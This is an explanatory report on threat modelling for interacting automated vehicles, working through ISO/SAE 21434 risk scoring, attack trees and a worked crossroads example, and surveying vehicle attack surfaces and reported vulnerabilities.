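# Threat modelling for autonomous vehicles that interact: attack surfaces, worst-case assumptions and their limits

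## How automated vehicles interact and what a threat model is

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose own hardware and software can drive it without a human driver, in conditions that its manufacturer has specified. A threat model is a description of what needs protecting, from whom, through which entry points an attacker might reach it, and what the analyst assumes the attacker cannot do. Engineers write threat models for many kinds of computer system, but vehicles need their own because a wrong output can misdirect a heavy object moving among people, and because faults and attacks can spread between cars that share a road, a radio channel or an operator.

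Automated vehicles are already in commercial service. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered 200 million driverless miles by August 2026 (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Common international rules, described by UN News in June 2026, require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems throughout the life of a driving system and to show that it poses no unreasonable risk.

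### How an automated vehicle drives

Engineers usually divide automated driving into five stages. Sensing collects raw measurements from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception turns those measurements into a description of the scene, including the position and speed of each road user, such as a cyclist or a van. Prediction estimates where each of them will be over the next few seconds, planning picks the vehicle's own path and speed, and control converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. The cycle repeats many times a second.

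European law calls the same functions the "dynamic driving task", which excludes only strategic choices such as the destination. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) divided the task by timescale. Operational functions, such as braking for an emerging hazard, worked over milliseconds, and tactical ones, such as overtaking, over seconds. The March 2026 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), divides the task by what each function does. Operational functions now control the vehicle's motion, and tactical functions cover perception, planning and decision-making.

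In practice the stages can merge. Waymo's research prototype EMMA mapped raw camera data directly to planned paths, detected objects and road layout, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, though its developers noted its poor spatial reasoning and heavy computing requirements. Waymo's commercial system uses rapid sensor fusion for real-time control and a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, for hints about unusual scenes. Waymo (2026) found that such a model is too slow to handle control on its own. A Waymo vice president told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on single "end-to-end" systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, but the design does matter to a security analyst, because separate stages pass along a list of objects that a second program can check,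 and a single network may not produce one.

Every driving system has an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions it was designed for, including the kind of road, the weather and the time of day. A car that leaves this domain, or can't finish its trip for some other reason, has to end up somewhere safe. The European Commission defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". In *Minimal risk condition*, the British standards body BSI lists mechanical breakdown and failure of the driving system among the triggers. A proposal for UN guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises in *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, gives the examples of stopping in the lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot. A car that stops in its lane lowers its own risk of a crash but may block an ambulance.

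### Three ways in which vehicles affect one another

The oldest way vehicles interact is by sharing a road, which needs no radio. They are obstacles to each other, react to each other's movements, and block each other's view. A planner has to predict what the car ahead will do while that car's software is predicting the planner's next move. A vehicle that works from a single viewpoint can miss hidden hazards and react too late in dense traffic, according to *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of some 400 publications.

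Vehicles also affect one another through what they send. V2X, short for vehicle-to-everything, is radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment, pedestrians' devices or networks. A message may carry no more than the sender's position and speed, or it may carry sensor data, lists of detected objects or an intended manoeuvre. When several vehicles pool what their sensors pick up, so that each has a fuller picture than its own sensors give, engineers call it collaborative perception. It comes in three main types:

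- Early fusion combines the raw data, such as camera images or lidar points, before any network has interpreted them.
- Intermediate fusion combines features, the arrays of numbers into which each car's network has condensed its own data.
- Late fusion combines finished detections, usually boxes with a position, a size and a speed.

Early fusion preserves the most detail, but it strains the radio link, and small errors in clocks or positions distort the merged picture. Most research has gone into intermediate fusion. *Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2025) counted only 6 studies of early fusion and 15 of late fusion, and attributed the preference for intermediate fusion to its balance of accuracy and bandwidth. However, intermediate fusion assumes that every car uses the same feature-extracting network. According to the dataset paper *SimBEV2X* (2026),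 accuracy falls sharply when the networks differ, which makes the method impractical where cars of different makes meet. Late fusion works across makes and needs little bandwidth, but it cannot recover an object that every car's detector has missed.

How much of this works on real roads is uncertain. Hu and colleagues found that most evaluation still uses simulation, curated benchmarks and offline tests. They also point out that a shared observation is useful only if encoding, transmission, fusion and planning all finish before the control deadline, so safety-critical functions keep a fallback path on board.

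The third link is dependence on the same operator, servers and software, which can connect cars that never meet. On 20 December 2025 a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask the company for confirmation. They got through 7,000 dark signals, but some froze and caused jams, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The cars delayed one another because their requests waited in a queue at the company. The requests had overwhelmed the company's ability to answer them, and Waymo told the fleet to pull over, according to Smart Cities Dive.

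Shared software is a less obvious form of the same dependence. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a driver, a simulator that tests it and a "critic" that grades it, all built on one underlying model. Waymo presents this as a strength, but it also means that a blind spot in the model could, in principle, recur in the tools meant to find it.

### Five cars at a crossing

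The following invented example contains all three links. Five automated cars that share perception data approach a crossroads. One company operates four of them. Car E is the ego vehicle, the one whose safety is under analysis. A van stands at the right-hand kerb just before the crossroads, and behind it a pedestrian is about to step into the road.

| Car | Position | Operator | View behind the van |
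|---|---|---|---|
| E (ego vehicle) | Approaching the van | The company | No |
| A | Oncoming, on the far side of the junction | The company | Yes |
| B | Waiting in the side street on the right | Another owner | Yes |
| C | Following E | The company | No |
| D | Following C | The company | No |

Some illustrative numbers show what the shared data is worth. Suppose E travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), needs half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is the reaction distance plus the braking distance:

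*d = vt + v²/2a = 10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 15 metres*

If E's own sensors first detect the pedestrian at 12 metres, E can't stop in time. It has 7 metres left for braking and reaches the pedestrian at about 5.5 metres per second, or 20 km/h. If a report from A or B arrives when E is still 25 metres away, E can stop with 10 metres to spare.

Alternatively, E could slow to 8 metres per second, at which speed it would need only 10.4 metres to stop and could do without the report. A designer who instead lets E keep its higher speed whenever A and B report an empty road makes E's ability to stop in time depend on their reports, which gives an attacker a reason to target them.

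Something very similar happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A child ran from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school and was struck by a Waymo car, according to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened an investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, in a statement quoted in Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026). Since the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, the braking removed roughly seven-eighths of it. NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. It estimated that 3,067 vehicles used the same generation of the driving system.

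What counts as harm at the invented crossing differs for each party. For the pedestrian, it is being struck. For E and its passengers, it is any collision, including one from behind if E brakes hard for a pedestrian who doesn't exist and C is following too closely. For the city's traffic, it is a blocked junction, because four cars of one fleet stopped in their lanes hold up buses and fire engines even if nobody is hurt.

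These interests conflict. A rule that E must stop for every reported pedestrian protects the real one, but it also lets anyone who can send a false report close the junction. If E stops only when most of the cars report a pedestrian, false alarms become harder to stage. But three of the five cars cannot see behind the van, so E would ignore a person whom both of the other cars have detected.

### The vocabulary of a threat model

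An asset is anything whose loss or corruption would cause harm. Examples include the pedestrian's life, E's ability to brake and the accuracy of the shared object list. Assets inside the software are less visible. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a study of camera-based driving, counts a model's architecture, weights and configuration among them.

The adversary is the attacker as the analyst models him, with assumed goals, knowledge, access and resources. Access often matters most. In the same study, physical access lets an attacker manipulate objects around the vehicle or interfere with exposed sensors, while privileged access lets him change stored data, model parameters or software. At the crossing, somebody standing beside the van has physical access, and a dishonest employee with a login to the company's servers has privileged access.

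The attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can try to get into a system, influence it or take data out of it. This definition is slightly shortened from the *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute. E's surface includes its cameras, its radio, the channel for software updates and the line to the company's support staff. The extent of the surface depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. If the system is E alone, A is an outside source of data, but if the system is the whole fleet, every exposed port on A is also part of the surface.

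A trust boundary is a line across which a system should not accept data without checking it. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) draws it around each vehicle, leaving other cars, roadside units, cloud services and even the update server outside. The company at the crossing might prefer a wider line around its four cars, so that E accepts A's reports at once and checks only B's. That saves time, but it puts an attacker who controls the company's server inside the line.

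*Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025), a survey, advises designers to decide first who is reliable and to add cryptographic protection afterwards. This order makes sense because a valid digital signature on A's message establishes who sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether a pedestrian is standing behind the van. A compromised car with valid credentials can sign a false message.

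### Threats, faults and functional insufficiencies

"Threat" has a wide and a narrow sense. NIST uses the wide sense, which covers any circumstance or event that could do damage through an information system, for example by unauthorized access or denial of service, whether or not anyone intends it. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* goes further and lists rain, fog and snow as external actors alongside the remote attacker. For vehicles, the narrow sense is more useful, in which a threat exists only when someone intends harm.

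A fault, by contrast, is an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure, according to a European Commission regulation. The regulation also recognises hazards that arise "without system faults", and lists functional insufficiencies, such as a missed detection, among their causes. In those cases every component works as designed, but the result is still unsafe.

All three can produce the same accident. Suppose E receives no report of the pedestrian and drives on. An intruder in the company's server may have deleted the pedestrian from A's list and jammed B's radio. Alternatively, A's lidar may have failed and B's transmitter may be dead. Or both cars may be working properly, but their detectors have mistaken a person in a grey coat for part of a grey van. In each case, E's record of the shared data might show the same empty road behind the van.

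The remedies are different, though. Engineers can estimate how often a lidar fails, and a second, independent sensor makes a total loss much less likely. An insufficiency recurs under the same conditions in every car that runs the same detector, so a second copy of that detector adds little. An attacker chooses the moment and can disable the backup along with the original, so a failure rate measured in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how often an attack will succeed. An attacker can also exploit an insufficiency by creating the conditions in which the detector errs. The car industry's procedure for threats, called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), therefore starts from what an attacker could do and how difficult the attack would be.

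## How a threat model for a vehicle is built, step by step

TARA is part of the car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). The standard covers the electronics of mass-produced vehicles from the first concept to decommissioning. Its use is voluntary, but UN Regulation No. 155, which authorities apply when they approve vehicle types for sale, makes threat analysis compulsory.

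The regulation requires a manufacturer to pass two checks, according to guidelines from the Italian Type Approval Authority (2022). One is an audit of the company's cybersecurity management system, which leads to a certificate, and the other is the assessment and testing of each vehicle type. In the European Union the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

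The manufacturer must identify the critical elements of each vehicle type and carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that includes interactions with external systems, according to the paraphrase of the rule in The Art of Service's *Vehicle type cybersecurity risk identification*. Nobody can prove that a list of attacks is complete, however. The official text on EUR-Lex defines risk assessment less strictly, as finding risks, working out how large they are and deciding whether they are tolerable. ISO/SAE 21434 offers a way of doing this. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, who assess such work, report in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (2025) that customers now request evidence of compliance with the standard throughout the supply chain.

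*Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) lists seven steps in the procedure: asset identification, threat scenario identification, impact rating, attack path analysis, attack feasibility rating, risk determination and risk treatment.

### From the asset to the attack path

In the crossing example, the analyst works for the maker of E. The thing under analysis is an item, the standard's term for the components that together carry out one function of the vehicle. Here the function is using other cars' reports to choose E's speed, and the item consists of the radio receiver, the software that merges the reports and the rule that sets the speed.

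In a rule invented for this example, the merging software makes E brake for a distant object only if every car with a view of the spot reports it. Its designers chose this rule to stop false reports from closing the junction. So if B reports that the space behind the van is empty, E ignores the pedestrian on A's list and keeps its speed.

The analyst starts with the assets and the properties of each that need protecting, usually confidentiality, integrity or availability. Here the asset is E's merged list of objects, and the property is its integrity. If the list is wrong, E detects the pedestrian only at 12 metres and hits them at about 20 km/h. Under the standard, this outcome is a damage scenario, which is an adverse consequence that involves a vehicle and affects a road user, including a pedestrian.

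A threat scenario is the possible cause. Here B, a participant with valid credentials, leaves the pedestrian out of its report. To find scenarios they might otherwise overlook, many analysts use STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat.

| Category | Meaning | Example at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | An outsider sends reports in A's name |
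| Tampering | Altering data | B's owner changes the list that B sends |
| Repudiation | Denying an action | B's owner later denies that B reported an empty road |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong people | A listener uses the reports to follow a passenger |
| Denial of service | Making a service unavailable | A jammer blocks the reports from A and B |
| Elevation of privilege | Exceeding one's permissions | A device with no right to report objects does so |

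STRIDE is a prompt for finding threats, and two careful analysts can classify the same threat differently. For example, ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, classified a car sending its messages too rarely as a repudiation threat, because nothing obliged cars to keep logs of what they had sent. *Security-Minded Verification of Cooperative Awareness Messages*, by Farrell, Bradbury and colleagues, classified the same behaviour as denial of service.

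In the third step, the analyst rates the damage as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. A collision at 20 km/h can kill a frail pedestrian, so the safety impact is severe. The financial and operational impacts are moderate, and the privacy impact is negligible. The standard lets analysts concentrate on the worst category, which here is safety.

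The next step is to describe the attack path, the series of actions that would carry out the threat. B's owner gains control of the software that compiles B's report and makes it omit the pedestrian. B signs and sends the report, and E verifies the signature and accepts the content.

Most threats can be carried out in several ways, which an attack tree lays out in a diagram. The root is the attacker's goal, and the analyst splits it into smaller goals until each is simple enough to rate. The attacker needs to achieve only one of the smaller goals under an OR branch, but all of them under an AND branch. According to Unger and colleagues, the idea goes back to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss introduced in 1991.

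At the crossing, the root is "no pedestrian on E's list". Because E requires unanimity, the branch below it is an OR, and corrupting either A's report or B's is enough. If one report were enough to make E brake, the branch would be an AND, and the attacker would have to corrupt both. The merging rule therefore affects how many cars an attacker needs as well as perception accuracy.

### Feasibility, risk and treatment

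The standard offers three example methods for rating how easy an attack is. The most detailed, the attack-potential method, adds up points for five factors, and a higher total means a harder attack. The table uses the values that Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, and Unger and colleagues both give. The two estimates for B's owner are invented and differ only in how long the attack takes and how skilled the attacker has to be.

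| Factor | Points | Expert, up to six months | Proficient, up to one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 | 17 | 4 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 0 | 0 |
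| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 26 | 10 |
| Feasibility | High 0–13, medium 14–19, low 20–24, very low 25 or more | Very low | High |

The window of opportunity scores zero because owners can work on their own cars for as long as they like. Breier and Hou observe that analysts easily overlook owners as attackers. An attack on one's own car is in scope when the damage falls on somebody else, though it seems not to be because the standard rates harm to road users.

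A matrix then combines feasibility with impact into a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard gives this one as an example:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a severe impact, the six-month estimate gives a risk of 2 and the one-month estimate gives 5, the highest value in the matrix.

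In the last step the company decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. It might well retain a risk rated 2 and record its reasons, but it would have to act on one rated 5. It could avoid the risk by having E slow to 8 metres per second beside every parked van, whatever the other cars report. Sharing the risk with an insurer would pay for the damage but wouldn't protect the pedestrian. The company could reduce the risk by letting a single report make E brake, though anyone able to send one false report could then stop E.

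Suppose the company chooses the single-report rule. The attacker must now corrupt A as well as B, and the analyst must score the two together. Assume that corrupting A would take a proficient attacker a month, with confidential knowledge and a moderate window, which scores 18 points. B's part still scores 10. Unger and colleagues add the values under an AND branch, which gives 28 points, a very low feasibility and a risk of 2. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) rates a path by its hardest step, which gives 18 points, a medium feasibility and a risk of 4. Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020), in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, take the highest level of expertise that any step needs, and doing the same for every factor also gives 18. Whether the new rule looks sufficient therefore depends on which convention the analyst uses to combine the scores.

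### How much rests on the guesses

The estimates differ in two guesses, time and expertise, and time matters far more. Cutting the time from six months to one while still requiring an expert lowers the total from 26 to 13, which is high feasibility. Keeping six months but requiring only a proficient attacker lowers it to 23, which is low feasibility. Time matters more because going from one month to six adds 13 points, while the medium and low bands together span only 11.

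Published versions of the time scale differ. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) takes its scale from ISO/IEC 18045, a general standard for evaluating IT security, and gives 10 points for up to six months. Röttgermann and colleagues give six months 4 points. The estimate that came to 26 points would come to 19 on the first scale and 13 on the second, so the same judgement about B's owner can be rated very low, medium or high. An analyst should take the numbers from the standard itself.

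The window of opportunity is also open to interpretation. B's owner has unlimited access to B, but the attack hurts somebody only when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in front of a car like E. An analyst who counts the wait for that moment and rates the window as difficult adds 10 points to both totals, and the one-month estimate then falls from high to low. Breier and Hou cite criticism from within the industry that analysts understand this factor very differently and that the results often don't match reality.

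Their calculations show the same instability for attacks on hardware. In one example, an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a chip while it checks whether software is genuine. This attack on the same chip can receive any of the four ratings, depending on who carries it out and whether someone has already published the procedure.

Röttgermann and colleagues accept that experts will judge the factors differently and that no scoring system can prevent this. They studied HEAVENS, an alternative method that leaves out elapsed time because its developers consider it secondary. Across all 256 combinations of the other four factors, HEAVENS gave the same feasibility as the attack-potential method in 189 cases and never differed by more than one level. However, they had calculated the time score from those four factors, so we can't tell from the comparison what happens when an analyst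 estimates time independently. For B's owner, HEAVENS gives a high feasibility on both estimates.

The standard's two simpler methods avoid guesses about time, but at a price. One looks only at the attacker's distance, and rates an attack over a network as high, from an adjacent position as medium, through local access as low and through physical access as very low. The other borrows four measures from CVSS, a scoring system for software vulnerabilities, and multiplies them:

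*E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U*

*V* stands for the attack vector, *C* for complexity, *P* for the privileges the attacker needs and *U* for whether a user has to take part. For physical access, *V* is 0.20 and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so *E* cannot exceed 0.91, and any value up to 1.05 counts as very low. Breier and Hou point out that both methods therefore rate every physical attack as very low, however weak the component. If B's owner has to open up B to change its software, the attack gets the lowest rating however well B is protected.

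### Whether AI tools make old ratings obsolete

AI tools might let less skilled people carry out attacks faster. If they helped B's owner as much as the one-month estimate supposes, the rating would rise from very low to high, and an old decision to retain the risk would no longer be defensible. This calculation shows only how the rating would change, not that AI has had this effect on attacks against cars.

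If the tools only speed up known kinds of attack, the lists of attack paths in existing threat models should need less revision than the scores given to those paths.

An attack's feasibility rating can become outdated because its time factor is defined by what experts know on the day of the rating. In Breier and Hou's example of an electromagnetic pulse attack, the first attacker needs up to six months, and the attack scores 27, which means very low feasibility. Once someone has published the procedure, another expert needs up to a week, and the score falls to 11, which means high feasibility. AI tools that shorten the search for a method could have a similar effect without any publication, though the evidence on vehicles is about published attacks, not AI.

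Reductions in time and skill would have less effect on attacks that are difficult for other reasons. Suppose an outsider needs specialised equipment and has to remove a part from somebody else's car unnoticed, which makes the window of opportunity difficult. With the same time, skill and knowledge as in the six-month estimate, that attack scores 40. Cutting the time to a month and the skill to proficient brings the score to 24, which still means low feasibility. The claim that AI makes old ratings obsolete is therefore plausible for ratings that depend mainly on time and expertise, but weaker for those that depend on access and equipment.

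Breier and Hou propose that analysts should normally rate the effort an attack takes someone who repeats a known method, and assume a component has no resistance until there is evidence of it. This rule would also guard against better attack tools. Since cars can stay in service for well over a decade, it seems more prudent than rating the first attacker's effort. A worst-case analysis goes further and assigns no likelihoods at all. Updating the threat model is still a problem. Czekster warns in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (2025) that a revised model may be obsolete by the time the analyst finishes it.

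### What recent methods add

Analysts can make ratings less subjective by taking them from a shared catalogue. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) links STRIDE to CAPEC, the MITRE Corporation's public catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns. The analyst picks a STRIDE category, looks up matching patterns and uses the typical likelihood, severity and required skill listed for them.

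They tested the method on two examples from the standard, both about a car's headlamps. The method gave a risk of 3 to an attack that switches the lamps off with a false signal, where the standard gives 4. Both gave 2 to an attack that floods the system with messages. Two textbook examples are weak evidence that the method works, and the scoring has a flaw. It adds points for likelihood to points for required skill and gives more points for greater skill, so an attack that demands more skill is rated as more feasible. If the skill points were reversed, the flooding attack would score 3 and no longer match the standard.

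Defences can go into the tree as well. Mollah, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree*, drew a tree with eight basic attacks, attached defences to each and calculated a vulnerability index *ν* from 0 (most secure) to 1:

*ν = max{α(1 − n/5), αβ} if α > 0*

*ν = max{1 − n/5, β}/3 if α = 0*

Here *n* is the number of defences against the attack, up to five. The weight *α* is 1 with no defence, 0.5 with one or two and 0 with three or more. The weight *β* ranges from 1 with no intrusion detection to 0 with the best. An attack scores 0.40 with one defence and basic detection (*β* = 0.67), and 0.13 with three defences and standard detection (*β* = 0.33).

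To evaluate the method, Mollah and colleagues compared the index before and after adding defences. They chose the weights themselves and used no data from real attacks, so the improvement follows largely from the formula. The index also counts defences whether or not they would work. For example, a digital signature would lower the score for B's false report, even though B signs that report correctly.

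Farrell and colleagues used formal proof to check whether a threat can cause harm. They studied cooperative awareness messages, in which cars regularly broadcast their position, speed and heading. Their model has three cars in a convoy. The leader picks a speed of 1, 3 or 5 units, the last car copies it, and the middle car takes the average of the speeds the other two report. Using a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a model, they confirmed that the cars never collide.

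The researchers then added an attacker who could replace messages on their way to the middle car. The checker found a run that ends in a crash. In that run, the attacker tells the middle car that the leader's speed is 1 when it is really 5. The middle car slows down, and the last car, still matching the leader's speed, drives into it.

This is stronger evidence than a score because it gives the exact sequence of events from the false message to the collision. But it holds only for a simple model with a few fixed speeds, and Farrell and colleagues know of no systematic way to find every model in which spoofing matters. They also left message tampering out of the proofs, arguing that signatures deal with it in practice. That leaves out a sender that lies, as B does at the crossing.

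### Harm that arises between vehicles

Both cars that collide in the convoy follow their rules. The last car receives only true messages, so an analysis of that car alone would show no attack on it. An analysis of the middle car would show the false message, but the message's direct effect is only to slow that car down. Modelling the cars together reveals the collision.

The standard doesn't lead analysts to do that. ISO/SAE describes the work "from the perspective of a single item", and an item performs a function of one vehicle. Analysts may consider outside systems such as servers, but these are not in the standard's scope. They can include an entry about harm to people outside the car, since a damage scenario only has to involve a vehicle and affect a road user, but no one company has the information to fill it in.

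The makers of E and B could each complete about half of the entry for the crossing. E's maker knows what a false report would do to E, but has to guess how hard it is to tamper with B. B's maker can test B's defences, but doesn't know that E will ignore A's report of a pedestrian whenever B reports an empty road.

A blocked junction is even harder to record. If a false alarm makes four cars from one fleet stop in their lanes, each car has reached its minimal risk condition and, on its own, has caused at most a moderate disruption. An analyst who rates one car at a time would miss the combined effect of all four, including the delay to a fire engine waiting behind them.

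Current rules only partly cover threats that arise when vehicles interact. Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to consider interactions with external systems, which should include messages from other cars, but the assessment still concerns one vehicle type. ETSI's list of threats to vehicle communication comes closer because, according to Farrell and colleagues, it includes messages that the receiver can verify as authentic but whose contents are incorrect. B's report is exactly this kind of message. However, the list covers threats to messages and doesn't rate what a group of cars would do in response.

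In September 2026 the UN group responsible for the regulation was discussing vehicles built in several stages, arrangements between approval authorities and the approval of single components, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Harm between vehicles was not among the topics. A companion to the standard, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, will introduce targets for how infeasible an attack should be once defences are in place. As Breier and Hou describe it, this refines how attacks are rated but does not change the unit of analysis.

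Some researchers have drawn the boundary more widely. *Securing Cloud-Assisted Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* applies STRIDE to 31 areas of trust across the vehicle, roadside computing and the cloud, and scores each threat partly by how many users it affects. This covers the servers, but each entry still belongs to a component, such as a camera or a cloud interface. The company at the crossing could go further by treating its four cars and their server as one system and including a blocked junction among the damage scenarios. It could not include B in that system, because someone else owns B and the company has no right to inspect it.

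## Attack surface: the vehicle's computers, networks and servers

All four of the company's cars at the crossing depend on its server, and each car has its own modem, internal network and set of small computers. An analyst mapping this part of the attack surface has to separate how an attacker gets in (entry) from what the attacker can do from there (reach). Guessing a customer's password is an easy way in but may only let a thief unlock one car. Breaking into the system that distributes software updates is probably much harder, but could let an intruder change how every car in the fleet drives.

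### From the company's servers to the brakes

| Component | What an attacker there could influence | Vehicles affected |
|---|---|---|
| Company servers and customer apps | Location data, accounts, remote commands such as unlocking | One car per account, or the whole fleet from the server |
| Remote-assistance link | Answers to a car's questions, and how long they take | Every car that the support centre serves |
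| Software updates | Any program that an update can replace | Every car that accepts the update |
| Cellular radio | Services that the car exposes to the mobile network | Potentially every car with the same flaw |
| Short-range radio, such as Wi-Fi | Usually the infotainment system (navigation, audio and phone) | Cars within range |
| In-vehicle network | Messages between control units | One car |
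| Control unit | One function, such as braking | One car |
| Driving computer | Path and speed | One car |

Entries lower in the table give an attacker more direct control over a car's motion but reach fewer cars. Updates are the exception because they can replace the driving software in many cars at once.

Servers are attractive targets because an attacker who controls one can send commands to cars without going near them. In 2022 the security researcher Sam Curry described flaws in web interfaces through which Hyundai and Genesis cars could be hacked remotely, as Bathgate reported in *Research*, an article for ITPro. The companies have since fixed the flaws. A connected car uses 5.1 cloud platforms on average, according to *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026), so its maker may not run all the servers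 that matter to its security.

Attackers can also reach a server through a car. *Driving into the Unknown* (2026), a study of infotainment systems, describes fixed credentials in a car's firmware that gave access to cloud-based fleet services. An attacker could take an infotainment unit apart at home and gain access to other people's cars. The simplest rating method in the car industry's standard would score this attack's feasibility as very low because it starts with physical access.

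Remote assistance gives an attacker more limited influence. Suppose E asks the company's staff whether it may pass the van, and an intruder answers yes. If E treats the answer as advice and still drives slowly enough to stop, the false answer does little harm. If the answer lets E go faster, it has the same effect as a false report from B. An intruder who only delays the answers could leave cars waiting across the city and, in the worst case, stop the whole fleet.

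Manufacturers protect updates with digital signatures, which the car checks before installing an update. An attacker needs the signing key, a flaw in the check, or a way to alter the software before the manufacturer signs it. In June 2026 the security company Kaspersky discovered malware for Android-based dashboard units that run firmware from the developer DoFun. It spread through the units' built-in updaters, according to The Hacker News' *Automotive Security*. The malware was designed for advertising fraud and relaying other people's internet traffic, not for interfering with driving, but it shows that criminals already use updaters as an entry point.

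Inside the car, many control units exchange messages over a CAN bus, a shared set of wires. On a classic CAN bus, every unit receives every message, and each message has a label for its content but no proof of who sent it. Malicious software on one unit can therefore imitate another. Manufacturers limit this by dividing the network into segments, with a gateway that decides which messages may cross. A control unit may also reject commands outside a permitted range. The driving computer is harder to contain because its job is to steer and brake, so its commands look legitimate to the units that carry them out. An attacker who controlled E's driving computer could make E ignore the pedestrian without a false report from B.

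In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely broke into a Jeep Cherokee through its infotainment system and took control of its steering and brakes, according to Centrum.cz's *Moderní auta mají nebezpečné slabiny. Hackeři mohou ovládnout vaše brzdy*. This is the best-known demonstration that an attacker who gets into one of a car's systems can reach others. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to fix the software. When the security firm Fortify Labs broke into a BYD Shark 6, it obtained location and call data and could operate the headlights and wipers, according to Focus.ua's *Програмне забезпечення автомобілів має сотні вразливостей*, which does not mention control over steering or brakes.

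### Where the reported weaknesses are

Most of what is known about how often such flaws occur comes from public databases. Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology studied 413 automotive software vulnerabilities reported between January 2022 and September 2024. Their paper appeared in *Software Quality Journal* on 12 September, according to Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*. The researchers took the records from the US National Vulnerability Database, checked them against other sources, and sorted them by affected software, severity and the stage of development at which each flaw arose.

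External applications, meaning mobile apps, websites and cloud services, had the most flaws, about 150 or 36.2% of the total. Software built into the vehicle came second with 23.5%. New Atlas reported in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* that the external share was almost three times what earlier research had found. Many of the flaws also occur on ordinary websites, including SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query.

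Such a change could arise merely because two research teams sort flaws differently. Basu and colleagues checked this by applying the method of the earlier study, which covered 2010 to 2019, to the newer records. The external share still rose, according to TRT Haber's *Arabanızın en büyük güvenlik zafiyeti beklenmedik bir yerde olabilir*. This makes the shift more credible but doesn't show why it happened. Companies have added many online services since 2010, and security researchers may also have spent more time examining them. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities* found an even larger share outside the vehicle, 321 flaws or 49.5% of its dataset, though it also counted charging stations. Cloud platforms accounted for 245 of the 321.

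The flaws also seem to have become more serious. Nearly 45% were of high severity and another 16% were critical, compared with 5% critical in an earlier study. But severity scores measure what a flaw could allow, and are little guide to whether anyone exploits it. Only 17 automotive flaws from the period were in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, according to Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik*. Basu stressed that not every flaw can be exploited remotely or gives access to driving controls, and that the proportion of cars open to attack can't be worked out from the study.

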